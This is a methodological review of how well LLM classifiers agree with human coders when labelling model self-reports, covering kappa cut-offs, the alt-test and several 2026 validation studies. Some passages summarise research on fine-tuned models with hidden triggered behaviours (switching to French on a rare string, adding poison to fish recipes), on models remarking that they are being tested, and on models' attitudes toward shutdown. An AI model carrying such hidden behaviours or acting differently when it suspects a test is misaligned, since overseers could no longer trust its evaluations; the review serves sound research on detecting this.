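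Low agreement with human coders on hedged answers does not necessarily mean the classifier is wrong. In *SciIntBench*, the judges agreed least with people on covertly framed prompts, but people also agreed least with one another on those prompts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found this pattern on a larger scale. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, coded them independently, and had 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers apply the same codebooks. The models disagreed most, with one another and with people, on the texts that also divided the three human coders. Clarifying a vague codebook improved agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically assume that a model is wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

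Adding human–human agreement to a subgroup table helps separate classifier errors from problems with the codebook. If two people agree on 95 percent of the answers that state uncertainty, but the classifier agrees with each of them on only 75 percent, the classifier is misreading those answers. If the two people also agree on only 75 percent, the codebook probably doesn't say clearly enough what counts as an affirmation. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a stricter version of this check for gold sets with a single final label. Two more people, who had no part in making those labels, code the same answers from the classifier's instructions, and their errors give an estimate of how much of the classifier's error comes from the task.

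Differential error matters even when the answers are ambiguous. Two coders who disagree about hedges may each code some of them as affirmations and end up with nearly equal overall rates. A classifier that codes every doubtful case as an affirmation will produce a higher rate than either coder, and the excess will be largest for the model that hedges most. The subgroup table should therefore show the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

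### A hedge code or a forced choice

A two-way code needs a rule for hedges, and that rule can determine the result. In the worked example, the affirmation rate is 5 percent if the 290 hedges count as non-affirmations, 19.5 percent if they count as affirmations, and 12.25 percent if each counts as half. The prompt that Berg and colleagues used supports either code for "I can't tell", which fails to report an experience but may contain a minimal description of one. Without a clear rule in the prompt, the coding of hedges depends on the classifier, which may code them differently for different models.

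Giving hedged answers half a point avoids an all-or-nothing decision, but a model that always hedges would then have the same DenialBench rate, 50 percent, as one that denies half the time and engages the other half.

If hedges have a separate code, researchers can later merge the three codes into two and show the result with hedges on either side. They can't recover hedges from a two-way code without rereading the answers. Fragments and other answers that make no recognisable claim should have a further code, or they will be counted as hedges and make models look more thoughtful than they are.

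A third level adds a second boundary to disagree about. In *KoAGE*, merging three levels into two raised the judge's agreement with the expert from 81 to 89 percent and its kappa from 0.72 to 0.77. The increase partly reflects an easier task with fewer distinctions to make, so it isn't enough reason to force a binary choice.

Even when a coding scheme includes a middle code, the classifier may not use it sensibly. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 768 replies to users who described manipulative or callous behaviour. The codes were refusing, reinforcing, corrective and ambivalent, and only 5 percent of replies were coded ambivalent. One user asked whether it was natural to tell their parents about their siblings' spending. GPT-5's reply began "Short answer: yes", called such honesty natural, and advised the user how to do it fairly. The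 paper presents this reply as corrective, though ambivalent seems at least as good a description. Three people checked 55 of the labels, and their majority agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.77. But that sample covered all four codes, so an estimate for ambivalent replies alone would rest on perhaps a dozen of them.

Researchers can also limit the model to fixed answers, as Kaiser and Enderby did by allowing only "Yes" or "No". This prevents a classifier from misreading the answer, but the model may still misinterpret the question. When Kaiser and Enderby asked about senses such as hearing and touch, Llama gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.58 for itself and 0.12 for language models in general. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, it often showed that they had taken "you" to mean the user, which a human coder could not have detected from a one-word answer.

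## What validation studies of self-report classifiers have found

Few published studies compare a self-report classifier with human coders. The most thorough, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Taras Kutsyk and Bartosz Zieliński, July 2026), tested whether models can describe behaviours trained into them and did not address consciousness. Two other 2026 studies compared judge models with people on related material, namely ordinary replies to users and transcripts in which a model may say that it has noticed a test.

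### Models that describe their own hidden behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as answering in French whenever a prompt contained a rare string of characters or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The eighth, a control, had none. Models with hidden behaviours rarely mention them when asked, so the researchers attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model describe what it has learned. They compared their own adapter, SAR, with an earlier one, IA. With each adapter, every model answered each of 100 questions about itself five times, producing 8,000 self-reports.

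Three classifiers coded these answers:

- The match classifier compared each self-report with a one-sentence description of the implanted behaviour and answered yes or no.
- The error classifier sorted the self-reports that didn't match. Its most important category was hallucination, a specific claim about a behaviour the model doesn't have.
- The scope classifier took matching self-reports from three of the models and coded them as broad ("I tend to say things that are not true") or narrow (a repeat of something in the training data, such as one false capital city).

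To validate the classifiers, Kutsyk and Zieliński drew samples of 173, 97 and 69 self-reports, one for each classifier. They set quotas for each verdict so that rare verdicts were well represented. For the match classifier, they took up to seven self-reports for every combination of model, adapter and verdict. Six raters coded the self-reports: the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The raters saw the same text as the classifier, but not its verdict or the adapter's name, and followed guidelines the researchers had fixed beforehand.

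The table gives each classifier's kappa with different raters.

| | Volunteers' majority | First author | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Majority of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Error (hallucination or not) | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Scope | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The last column is only partly a comparison with human coders. The volunteers labelled only 100 of the 173 self-reports in the match sample. For the other 73, the majority label comes from one author and two language models, so the models' labels can override the author's. Using only the human labels gives the same kappa of 0.53, but for those 73 self-reports "the human majority" is apparently just the first author's label. All three classifiers agreed more with that author than with anyone else, perhaps because the author knew what the codes were supposed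 to mean. The volunteers' figure for scope can be ignored because it is based on only nine self-reports.

On the match task, the author and the two AI raters agreed with one another (kappas of 0.64 to 0.66) more than any of them agreed with the classifier. Rater carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, and Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the classifier's errors are systematic.

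### Where the match classifier gave too much credit

The match classifier's "yes" labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80 against the human majority. It therefore returned "yes" about 25 percent more often than the human majority did (0.80/0.64 = 1.25). Kutsyk and Zieliński advise treating the reported success rates as approximate upper bounds.

The 25 percent describes the sample, however, which contains too many yeses by design. They make up about 45 percent of the sample but only about 34 percent of the 8,000 self-reports. Weighting the two verdicts by their real frequency lowers recall to roughly 0.72 and the excess to roughly 12 percent. The average also hides large differences between behaviours, as the raters' votes show:

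| Implanted behaviour | Votes confirming a "yes" | Votes confirming a "no" | Corrected match rate, SAR | Corrected match rate, IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to French | 25 of 28 | 45 of 48 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Inserts French phrases | 27 of 35 | 22 of 30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Phrases tasks as requests for cooperation | 3 of 29 | 43 of 45 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Formats replies as a command-line session | 16 of 35 | 23 of 26 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
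| Gives harmful advice | 40 of 51 | 41 of 49 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Brings up German nationalism | 28 of 32 | 36 of 48 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Gives false answers | 21 of 48 | 34 of 49 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

The corrected rates combine the classifier's verdicts on all 500 self-reports per cell with the raters' votes on the sampled ones. For example, if raters confirmed 80 percent of the classifier's yeses and overturned 10 percent of its noes, a reported rate of 30 percent would become 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 31 percent. For six of the seven behaviours, the correction did not change which adapter had the higher rate.

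For German nationalism, the correction reversed the order, raising the classifier's rates from 3 to 40 percent for SAR and from 9 to 15 percent for IA. If the raters are right, the classifier did not always overestimate the rates. But the raters coded only seven of SAR's roughly 485 rejected self-reports, so each stands for about 69, and changing the votes on one could move the corrected rate by up to 14 percentage points. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that SAR is better on this behaviour, though it is a good reason to code more of the rejected self-reports.

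One of the six unchanged orderings, the one for requests for cooperation, is just as fragile. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that SAR detects every hidden behaviour, including this one, which IA almost never detects. The classifier accepted 78 of SAR's 500 self-reports for this behaviour, but only three of the raters' 29 votes on accepted self-reports agreed with it. About seven of the nine percentage points in the corrected rate come from two votes on self-reports that the classifier had rejected. If raters confirmed five of the seven self-reports in a cell, the true precision could be anywhere from 29 to 96 percent.

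The headline figures also magnify false positives in a way the correction doesn't address, because they count a question as a success if any of its five answers matches. If the classifier had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting each incorrect answer, about 23 percent of questions with no correct answers would count as successes (1 − 0.95⁵). Self-report studies that measure whether a model "ever" affirmed consciousness in several attempts have the same problem.

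### A halving that shrank

Kutsyk and Zieliński's other main claim is that SAR roughly halves the hallucination rate. The classifiers labelled 59 percent of IA's self-reports as hallucinations and 29 percent of SAR's, a ratio of 2.03. To check this result, the researchers calculated how often raters saw a made-up behaviour in each of the error classifier's categories, then weighted the categories by their actual size for each adapter.

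| Whose labels | IA | SAR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| All raters | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.67 |
| AI raters | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.62 |
| Volunteers | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.27 |

SAR hallucinates less in every row, so the direction of the result looks sound. However, the paper retains the phrase "roughly halves", which overstates the effect, since ratios of 1.27 to 1.67 correspond to reductions of 21 to 40 percent.

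This is also a documented case of differential error. When all raters' labels are used, the rate for IA doesn't change, but the rate for SAR, the new adapter, rises by six points. The error classifier had missed more of SAR's hallucinations, perhaps because they more often resembled the harmless things that chatbots say about themselves.

The ratio for all raters is higher than for either the volunteers or the AI raters, which suggests that the first author's labels favoured SAR more than the others' did, though the paper doesn't list them separately here. Hiding the adapter's name may not have prevented this, since someone who built one of the adapters could recognise its style. The raters in this part also saw only self-reports that the match classifier had rejected, so the corrected rates leave out any made-up behaviour that the classifier had mistaken for the right one.

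The scope classifier did worst. Raters upheld about 30 percent of its "broad" codes. The paper reported 420 broad self-reports out of 500 for the model that gives false answers, and this correction would reduce that count to somewhere between 110 and 150. IA had produced none for that model. Raters seldom chose "broad" when the classifier had chosen "narrow" (7 of 110 votes), so a large difference between the adapters probably remains. For the German-nationalism model, the classifier had counted 37 broad self-reports for IA and 13 for SAR. Correcting these counts with the raters' votes gives about 4 and 11.

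The scope sample provided a second check on the match classifier, because raters could say that a self-report didn't describe the behaviour at all. The classifier had accepted every self-report in that sample, but 36 percent of the human votes rejected them, which fits the precision of 0.64 in the other sample. The two AI raters rejected only 14 percent.

Without this appendix, readers would have been left with the ratio of 2.03, the 420 broad self-reports and an order for one behaviour that was wrong, or at least doubtful. The samples are small, but Kutsyk and Zieliński chose them so that they could recalculate their results from them, and readers learn much more from this than they would have from a kappa of 0.53 alone.

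### People and judges rating the behaviour of 25 models

Contreras ran a larger human study on a different question, whether models behave the way they say they do. The study had 25 models rate statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" from 1 to 5. These ratings are the self-reports, and because they are already numbers, no classifier had to read them. People and judge models rated the models' replies to 20 everyday requests, so the agreement figures describe how well judges code behaviour, not how well a classifier reads a model's statements about itself.

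A panel of three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of the 2,500 replies on five traits, though no judge scored models from its own company. The human raters rated 300 of the replies. The table compares their agreement at two levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | People with one another, single replies | People with judges, single replies | People with judges, averages per model |
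|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusing) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness (adapting, engaging) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The first two columns are intraclass correlations, which fall when scores differ in level or in order, and the last is an ordinary correlation. Ordinary correlations between people and judges on single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

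The judges' correlation with the average human rating of deference was only 0.14, but noise in the human ratings limited how high it could have been. In the standard theory of measurement error, even a judge that always gave the true value could correlate with the human average by no more than the square root of that average's reliability. This limit is √0.20, or 0.45, for deference and √0.43, or 0.66, for guardedness. The judges came close to the limit on guardedness, with 0.60, but fell well short on deference, where their average correlation with one another was 0.32. Neither the human raters nor the models seem to have applied a consistent standard for what counted as deferential.

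Averaging scores across each model's replies improves agreement because it cancels random error, but it doesn't remove consistent bias. The panel could rank 25 models fairly well and still misjudge every reply from one of them. Agreement was also somewhat higher than it would be for ordinary replies, because Contreras chose the sample to include low, middling and high judge scores, and a wider range of scores produces higher correlations.

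### When self-reports agree with the judge but not with people

Across the five traits, models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

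Contreras suspects that judges' ratings and self-reports agree because both reflect a trained idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The correlation between them was 0.67 after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so those features don't explain the agreement. If Contreras is right, adding more judges would not help, since they would all have learned much the same idea.

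Contreras acknowledges that the evidence for this is thin. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not survive a correction for testing five traits. An earlier version of the analysis formally rejected the simplest explanation, that everybody measures the same trait with some noise, but it had mistakenly averaged questionnaire items that pointed in opposite directions. Fixing the mistake left only a suggestive pattern. Some of the gap is also due to noise in the human ratings, and allowing for it raises the human figure from 0.18 to about 0.26. The pattern was reversed for verbosity, where self-reports correlated at 0.40 with people and 0.20 with judges.

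Noise in the human ratings also complicates the paper's finding on verbosity. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in the replies, while people's correlated at 0.44, and Contreras treats this as an instance of judges confusing length with padding. But the reliability of the human averages for verbosity was only 0.31. Correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives 0.79, so people may have attended to length nearly as much as the judges did.

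The study's main lesson for validating self-report classifiers is that the evidence can be circular. If a model describes itself as cautious and a second model rates its replies as cautious, the two may agree for reasons largely unrelated to what a person would see in the replies.

### Judging whether a model says it is being tested

Some self-reports are about the model's situation. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) try to make safety tests harder to recognise and need to count how often a model remarks that it is in one. They use Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surroundings for the model being tested. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for "eval awareness". The transcript gets a 10 if the tested model explicitly states that the scenario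 is a test and explains how it knows, and at least a 7 if it says it is role-playing. Neither statement counts if the model running the scenario had already revealed this.

Petri's default judge scores about forty qualities in a single call. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with a judge that scores one quality per call using the same wording. An author rated 65 transcripts by hand, and the table compares the judges' scores with those ratings.

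| Judge | Qualities per call | Rank correlation | Average error, in points | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | All | 0.763 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| Opus 5 | One | 0.815 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.701 | 1.52 | −0.72 |
| Average of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.799 | 1.45 | −0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 0.490 | 2.71 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 0.162 | 3.08 | −2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.247 | 2.80 | −1.94 |

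For Opus 5, separate calls raised the rank correlation from 0.76 to 0.82. With 65 transcripts, the true correlation behind the 0.82 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.88, so the improvement alone isn't very convincing. The change in bias is more persuasive. Opus 5 rated awareness a full point too low on average when it scored everything at once, and scoring awareness separately removed most of that error. Welfare researchers who ask one classifier to code affirmation, distress, hedging and a dozen other things in one call should at least test whether separate calls change the codes. The choice of judge mattered more than the number of calls. GPT-5.4 performed so poorly with either method that Ahlqvist and colleagues consider it unusable for this purpose.

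The hand ratings have two weaknesses, and both probably make the judges look more accurate than they are. First, the author who made the ratings could see the judges' scores and explanations while rating. Hiding the judges' names and shuffling their order does not stop the scores from influencing the rater, an effect that Schroeder and colleagues found to be large. Second, a rater who sees several scores and picks a value in the middle will tend to match the average of two judges, which is the configuration the researchers adopted.

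The study also can't estimate how many remarks about testing every judge missed, because the researchers considered only the 72 of 352 transcripts that at least one judge had scored above 1. They then dropped seven in languages the rater couldn't assess. Since there was only one human rater, it is unclear whether an average error of 1.45 points is larger or smaller than the average difference between two people's scores.

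Ahlqvist and colleagues used the ratings to retest their main result. They paired transcripts from the same scenario and found that their method lowered human-rated awareness by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent interval 0.21 to 0.44). The comparison assumes that transcripts no judge had flagged contained no awareness, which favours neither method as long as the judges miss awareness equally often in both. They also measured whether the scenario stayed true to its instructions, but they had no human labels for this and reused the configuration that had worked for awareness.

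### What laboratories and the consciousness cluster disclose

Validated classifiers would be most useful for claims about experience and welfare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, includes a model welfare assessment. *Section 5*, an outside summary of that assessment, lists among the evidence automated and manual interviews about the model's circumstances, tests of which tasks it prefers, and monitoring of its apparent mood in real use. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, contributed findings from outside the company. Independent interviewers are valuable, but validating a classifier requires independent coders who read the same answers.

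The later assessment of Claude Opus 5 reports the results of such interviews as percentages. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Claude Opus 5*, relays that the model calls its own reports unreliable 97 percent of the time because it can't introspect. A person or a classifier has to decide which answers count toward that figure.

Classifier errors would probably change this figure little. If the classifier caught every answer that called self-reports unreliable but also wrongly flagged half of the others, a reported 97 percent would mean a true rate of 94 percent. The figure could be far off only if the classifier flagged nearly everything. If it wrongly flagged 90 percent of the other answers, the true rate would be 70 percent. That could happen if the instructions counted any expression of doubt, such as "I'm not certain what I feel", as a statement that self-reports are unreliable. Before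 citing the figure, a reader should check the assessment for the wording of the code, the number of answers and any comparison with human labels, which would be essential if the reported rate were only a few percent.

Some of the codes in these assessments are also open to dispute. *Anthropic is taking AI welfare seriously*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to an example of negative self-image in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had written that it should have been more consistent and that the "inconsistency is on me". One coder may read that as self-criticism and another as a routine customer-service apology. Before anyone tests whether a classifier can apply the code "negative self-image", two people could independently code a hundred such remarks to find out whether the code is usable.

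*Consciousness Cluster*, by Chua and colleagues, requires more of a classifier. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious, then measured how its attitudes changed on 20 topics not covered in the training, such as shutdown and the monitoring of its reasoning. Their announcement of the paper describes single questions and longer automated conversations, and reports shifts in "negative sentiment". It doesn't explain how they coded the answers, so readers would need to check the paper for that.

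The design has a partial safeguard because Chua and colleagues also trained models to say that they were not conscious or that they were running on a toaster. A classifier that labeled responses negative indiscriminately would have done so for those models too, and the toaster model showed no significant difference from the original GPT-4.1. But the controls can't rule out differential error. Only the model that claims to be conscious talks much about its feelings, and a classifier could easily mistake emotional vocabulary for an objection, as in "I would feel calm about being shut down," which expresses a feeling but no objection.

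An outsider could test this without retraining any models, because the researchers have released their datasets and evaluations. A useful gold set would contain answers about shutdown from the original model, the toaster model and the model that claims to be conscious. Blinded coders would then judge whether each answer expresses an objection to shutdown.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained five small models on a classifier's scores. They asked the models questions such as "Do you fear death?", had each model grade its own answers for how humanlike they were, and rewarded high grades. After reading answers to the evaluation questions, they judged that behaviour changed at a grade of about 7.5 and used that as the cut-off. Reading the answers is better than relying on the grades alone, but it doesn't give an error rate. An error rate measured before training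 would soon be out of date, because training is likely to make any phrase that the classifier overrates more common.

### How far the results carry over to claims about experience

The three studies with human labels differ in what they can establish about a classifier:

| Study | What people coded | Who coded it | Which answers they saw | What the design can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Self-reports of a trained behaviour | An author and three volunteers | Both positive and negative verdicts | Reliable error rates for one behaviour and adapter |
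| Contreras | Everyday replies | 151 online raters | Low, middling and high judge scores | Accuracy on single replies, or on self-reports |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Transcripts that may contain a remark about testing | One author, with the judges' scores in view | Only transcripts that a judge had flagged | Missed remarks, or human–human agreement |

Kutsyk and Zieliński's design is the best model for a study of experience claims because it can find errors in both directions and trace their effect on the results. However, their raters compared each self-report with a written description of the right answer, such as "I give harmful, dangerous or unethical advice". Someone coding a consciousness claim such as "there is something here that resembles curiosity" has only a codebook that defines how much resemblance counts as an affirmation. This kind of coding may be easier for blunt answers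 and harder for hedged ones.

Of the three decisions in their study, scope had the lowest agreement. It required raters to judge how much a statement claimed, which is probably the closest parallel to coding a hedged answer. In Contreras's study, agreement was lower for deference, which takes interpretation, than for caution, which is often explicit in the text. Both results fit the expectation that classifiers will handle flat denials of consciousness well but struggle to judge how much a qualified statement claims. However, neither study measured this. Berg and colleagues' classifier had to make such judgments about subjective experience, but they published no human codes.

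Error rates from these studies can't be used for a judge or type of self-report they didn't test. Given the same transcripts and instructions, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with human ratings, while Opus 5's had a correlation of 0.82. With the same prompt, Kutsyk and Zieliński's match classifier was good at recognising self-reports about switching to French but poor at recognising those about cooperation. A team that switches to a newer judge or adds a question about a different mental state therefore needs new human labels.

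Human coding need not be a huge project. To compare two models on three codes, a team could draw 50 answers for each combination of model and classifier code, or 300 in all, and have two people code them without seeing the classifier's labels. If the coders confirmed 80 percent of the answers that the classifier had coded as affirmations for one model, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. With seven answers per combination, the number Kutsyk and Zieliński used, the margin would be about 30 points.

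## Deciding whether the classifier may replace human coders

After measuring a classifier's agreement with the gold set, a team must decide whether it may code the remaining answers alone. Some researchers require a minimum kappa, some compare the classifier with a typical human coder, some run a formal test, and some base the standard on how the codes will be used. A classifier can meet one of these standards and fail another.

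### Fixed cut-offs

The most widely quoted labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977). They attached words to ranges of kappa in order to discuss an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they called the divisions arbitrary. The statistician Douglas Altman later changed some of the words. The University of York page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints both versions:

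| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Very good |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| From 0 up to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| Negative | Poor | No label |

Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are stricter. Researchers may rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and may draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs began as a working rule in a content analysis of television in the late 1960s. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page from a software manual, adds 0.900 as a third possible minimum. It also advises a sample large enough for coders to agree on each code at least five times by chance. If both coders use "affirmation" for 5 percent of answers, they agree on it by chance in 0.25 percent of answers,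 so five such agreements require a sample of 2,000 answers.

None of these numbers is based on a calculation of how much error a study can tolerate. Kappa also depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the comparison. The classifier in the worked example has a kappa of 0.55 for affirmations against everything else ("moderate"), 0.68 for three codes ("substantial") and 0.81 for three codes with quadratic weights ("almost perfect"). With 400 random answers, the interval around the 0.55 runs from 0.39 to 0.71, which spans three of the bands.

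The same kappa can be described with different labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, reports a kappa of 0.80 between two raters and calls it "substantial" agreement in one passage and "almost perfect" in another.

A cut-off is still useful as a warning. If alpha for the code that matters is below 0.667, researchers should find out why before publishing results based on that code. An alpha above 0.80 does not guarantee that the reported rate is right.

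### Parity with people

Human–human agreement on the same answers is a more sensible yardstick than a fixed number. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned it into a pass mark. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, and compared each model with three experts, whose average kappa with one another was 0.801. A model counted as "human-like" if its average kappa with the experts was within one standard deviation of theirs:

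z = (model's average kappa with people − people's average kappa with one another) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

Models also needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like, and four more agreed with the experts clearly more than the experts agreed with one another.

The standard deviation is the rule's weak point because three people produce only three kappas. A model with a kappa of 0.65 passes if theirs are 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, but a model with 0.79 fails if theirs are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81. The rule is therefore most lenient when one person codes differently from the others, which is also when the reference labels are least reliable.

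If human coders agree poorly with each other, showing that a classifier agrees with them equally well proves little, whichever agreement formula is used. Suppose two people agree at a kappa of 0.15 on whether phrases like "some dim functional analog to experience" are affirmations. A classifier that also reaches 0.15 with each of them could replace either one, but a paper shouldn't report an affirmation rate from any of the three until the codebook is improved.

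### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the informal comparison with a statistical test that gives a yes or no. It asks whether the classifier represents a group of coders about as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of answers. Calderon and colleagues found 50 to 100 answers enough in most cases.
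2. Leave out one coder. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining coders who chose the classifier's code, and the share who chose the code of the coder left out.
3. Whichever of the two has the higher share wins that answer. Equal shares are a tie.
4. Subtract the classifier's wins from the coder's wins and divide by the number of answers. Call the result d.
5. Choose a margin, ε, for how far the classifier may fall behind in exchange for being cheaper. Use a one-sided t-test to check that d is reliably below ε: t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the results (1, 0 or −1 for each answer) and n is the number of answers.
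6. Do the same for every coder, and correct the p-values for multiple testing. The classifier passes if it succeeds against at least half of the coders.

With three coders and two codes, a coder beats the classifier only when all three coders agree and the classifier assigns the other code. The classifier beats a coder only when that coder disagrees with the other two and the classifier matches them. All other cases are ties.

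Suppose three trained students and a classifier each code 100 answers as affirmation or not. The students are unanimous on 78 answers, and the classifier contradicts them on 12 of these. On the other 22, one student disagrees with the other two. With a margin of 0.15, the test gives:

| Left out | Coder wins | Classifier wins | Ties | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 9 | 79 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
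| Ben | 12 | 7 | 81 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Cleo | 12 | 2 | 86 | 0.10 | 0.085 |

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The classifier succeeds against Ana and Ben but not Cleo, so it passes with two out of three.

The students agree with one another on 81 to 89 percent of the answers, but the classifier agrees with them on only 77 to 83 percent. The classifier found 43 affirmations, compared with the students' 36, 31 and 32, because ten of the 12 answers on which it contradicted them were false affirmations. The test doesn't account for the direction of errors, so passing it is not evidence that the affirmation rate is right.

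The result also hinges on the margin:

| Margin | Coders the classifier succeeds against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 of 3 | Fails |
| 0.15 | 2 of 3 | Passes |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | Passes |

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money and experts tend to be more reliable. In their data, nearly every model they examined passed in nearly every case with margins above 0.3 and failed in nearly every case with margins below 0.05. Someone who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore make a model pass or fail. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and list the consequences of annotation mistakes among possible grounds.

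Rare codes cause a more serious problem. If four of 100 random answers are unanimous affirmations, a program that codes every answer as "not an affirmation" loses those four and ties nearly all the rest, so d is at most 0.04 and the program passes easily, even with a margin of 0.10. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and something like it happened in their experiments. Experts gave 89 percent of the summaries in one dataset the top score for consistency. The small model Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly top scores, was the only model to stand out for consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'.

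Their remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of how common its majority code is, so that affirmations and non-affirmations count equally. The program that never finds an affirmation then has a d of about 0.5 and fails. But because the four affirmations now carry half the weight, the effective sample size drops from 100 to about 15, half of the 30 answers that the t-test needs. A study of rare affirmations therefore needs both the weighted version and a sample with many more affirmations.

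Across ten datasets and six models from 2024, whether a model could replace human coders depended strongly on the task. Nearly all the models could replace crowdworkers who labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but with a plain prompt none could replace the experts who compared chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a dataset. When experts judged replies to queer teenagers on ten qualities, every model passed on sensitivity and all failed on four others, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A team with codes for affirmation, hedging and distress should therefore test the classifier on each code separately.

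Weak coders can also make the classifier look good. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could recruit poor coders for it to beat, and they ask researchers to report the coders' training and agreement with one another alongside the result. For teams with only one expert, they propose a variant that compares how well the classifier and a newly recruited non-expert match the expert.

### When coders have labelled different answers

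The alt-test needs the same people to label every answer, which is often impractical, especially with crowdworkers who code a few answers each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version without that requirement. All three people who developed the alt-test co-wrote the paper.

The AltRA-Test is a non-inferiority test, meaning that the classifier need not be better than a person but must not be worse by more than a stated amount. It requires at least three human codes per answer, from anybody:

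1. Draw answers at random with replacement, and draw three of the human codes for each one.
2. Make a copy in which the classifier's code replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human codes and for the mixed ones.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, then add the margin, which is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The classifier passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

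The margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. When people agree closely, the classifier has almost no room for error.

The classifier that passed the alt-test with a margin of 0.15 fails this one. The three students have an alpha of 0.67, and replacing one of them with the classifier lowers it to about 0.60. Disagreement (1 − alpha) therefore rises from 0.33 to about 0.40, an increase of more than a fifth. A program that never codes an affirmation also fails, because it turns every unanimous affirmation into a disagreement.

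Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When each model used its best prompt, 95 passed, but choosing that prompt using the same answers that decide the result is tuning on the test set. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none did on a dataset about loneliness, where the human coders' alpha was 0.90 and swapping in even the best model lowered it to 0.61.

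Photographs with known labels made it possible to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. This threshold is the minimum for a meaningful result, and it is a very low standard for publishable data.

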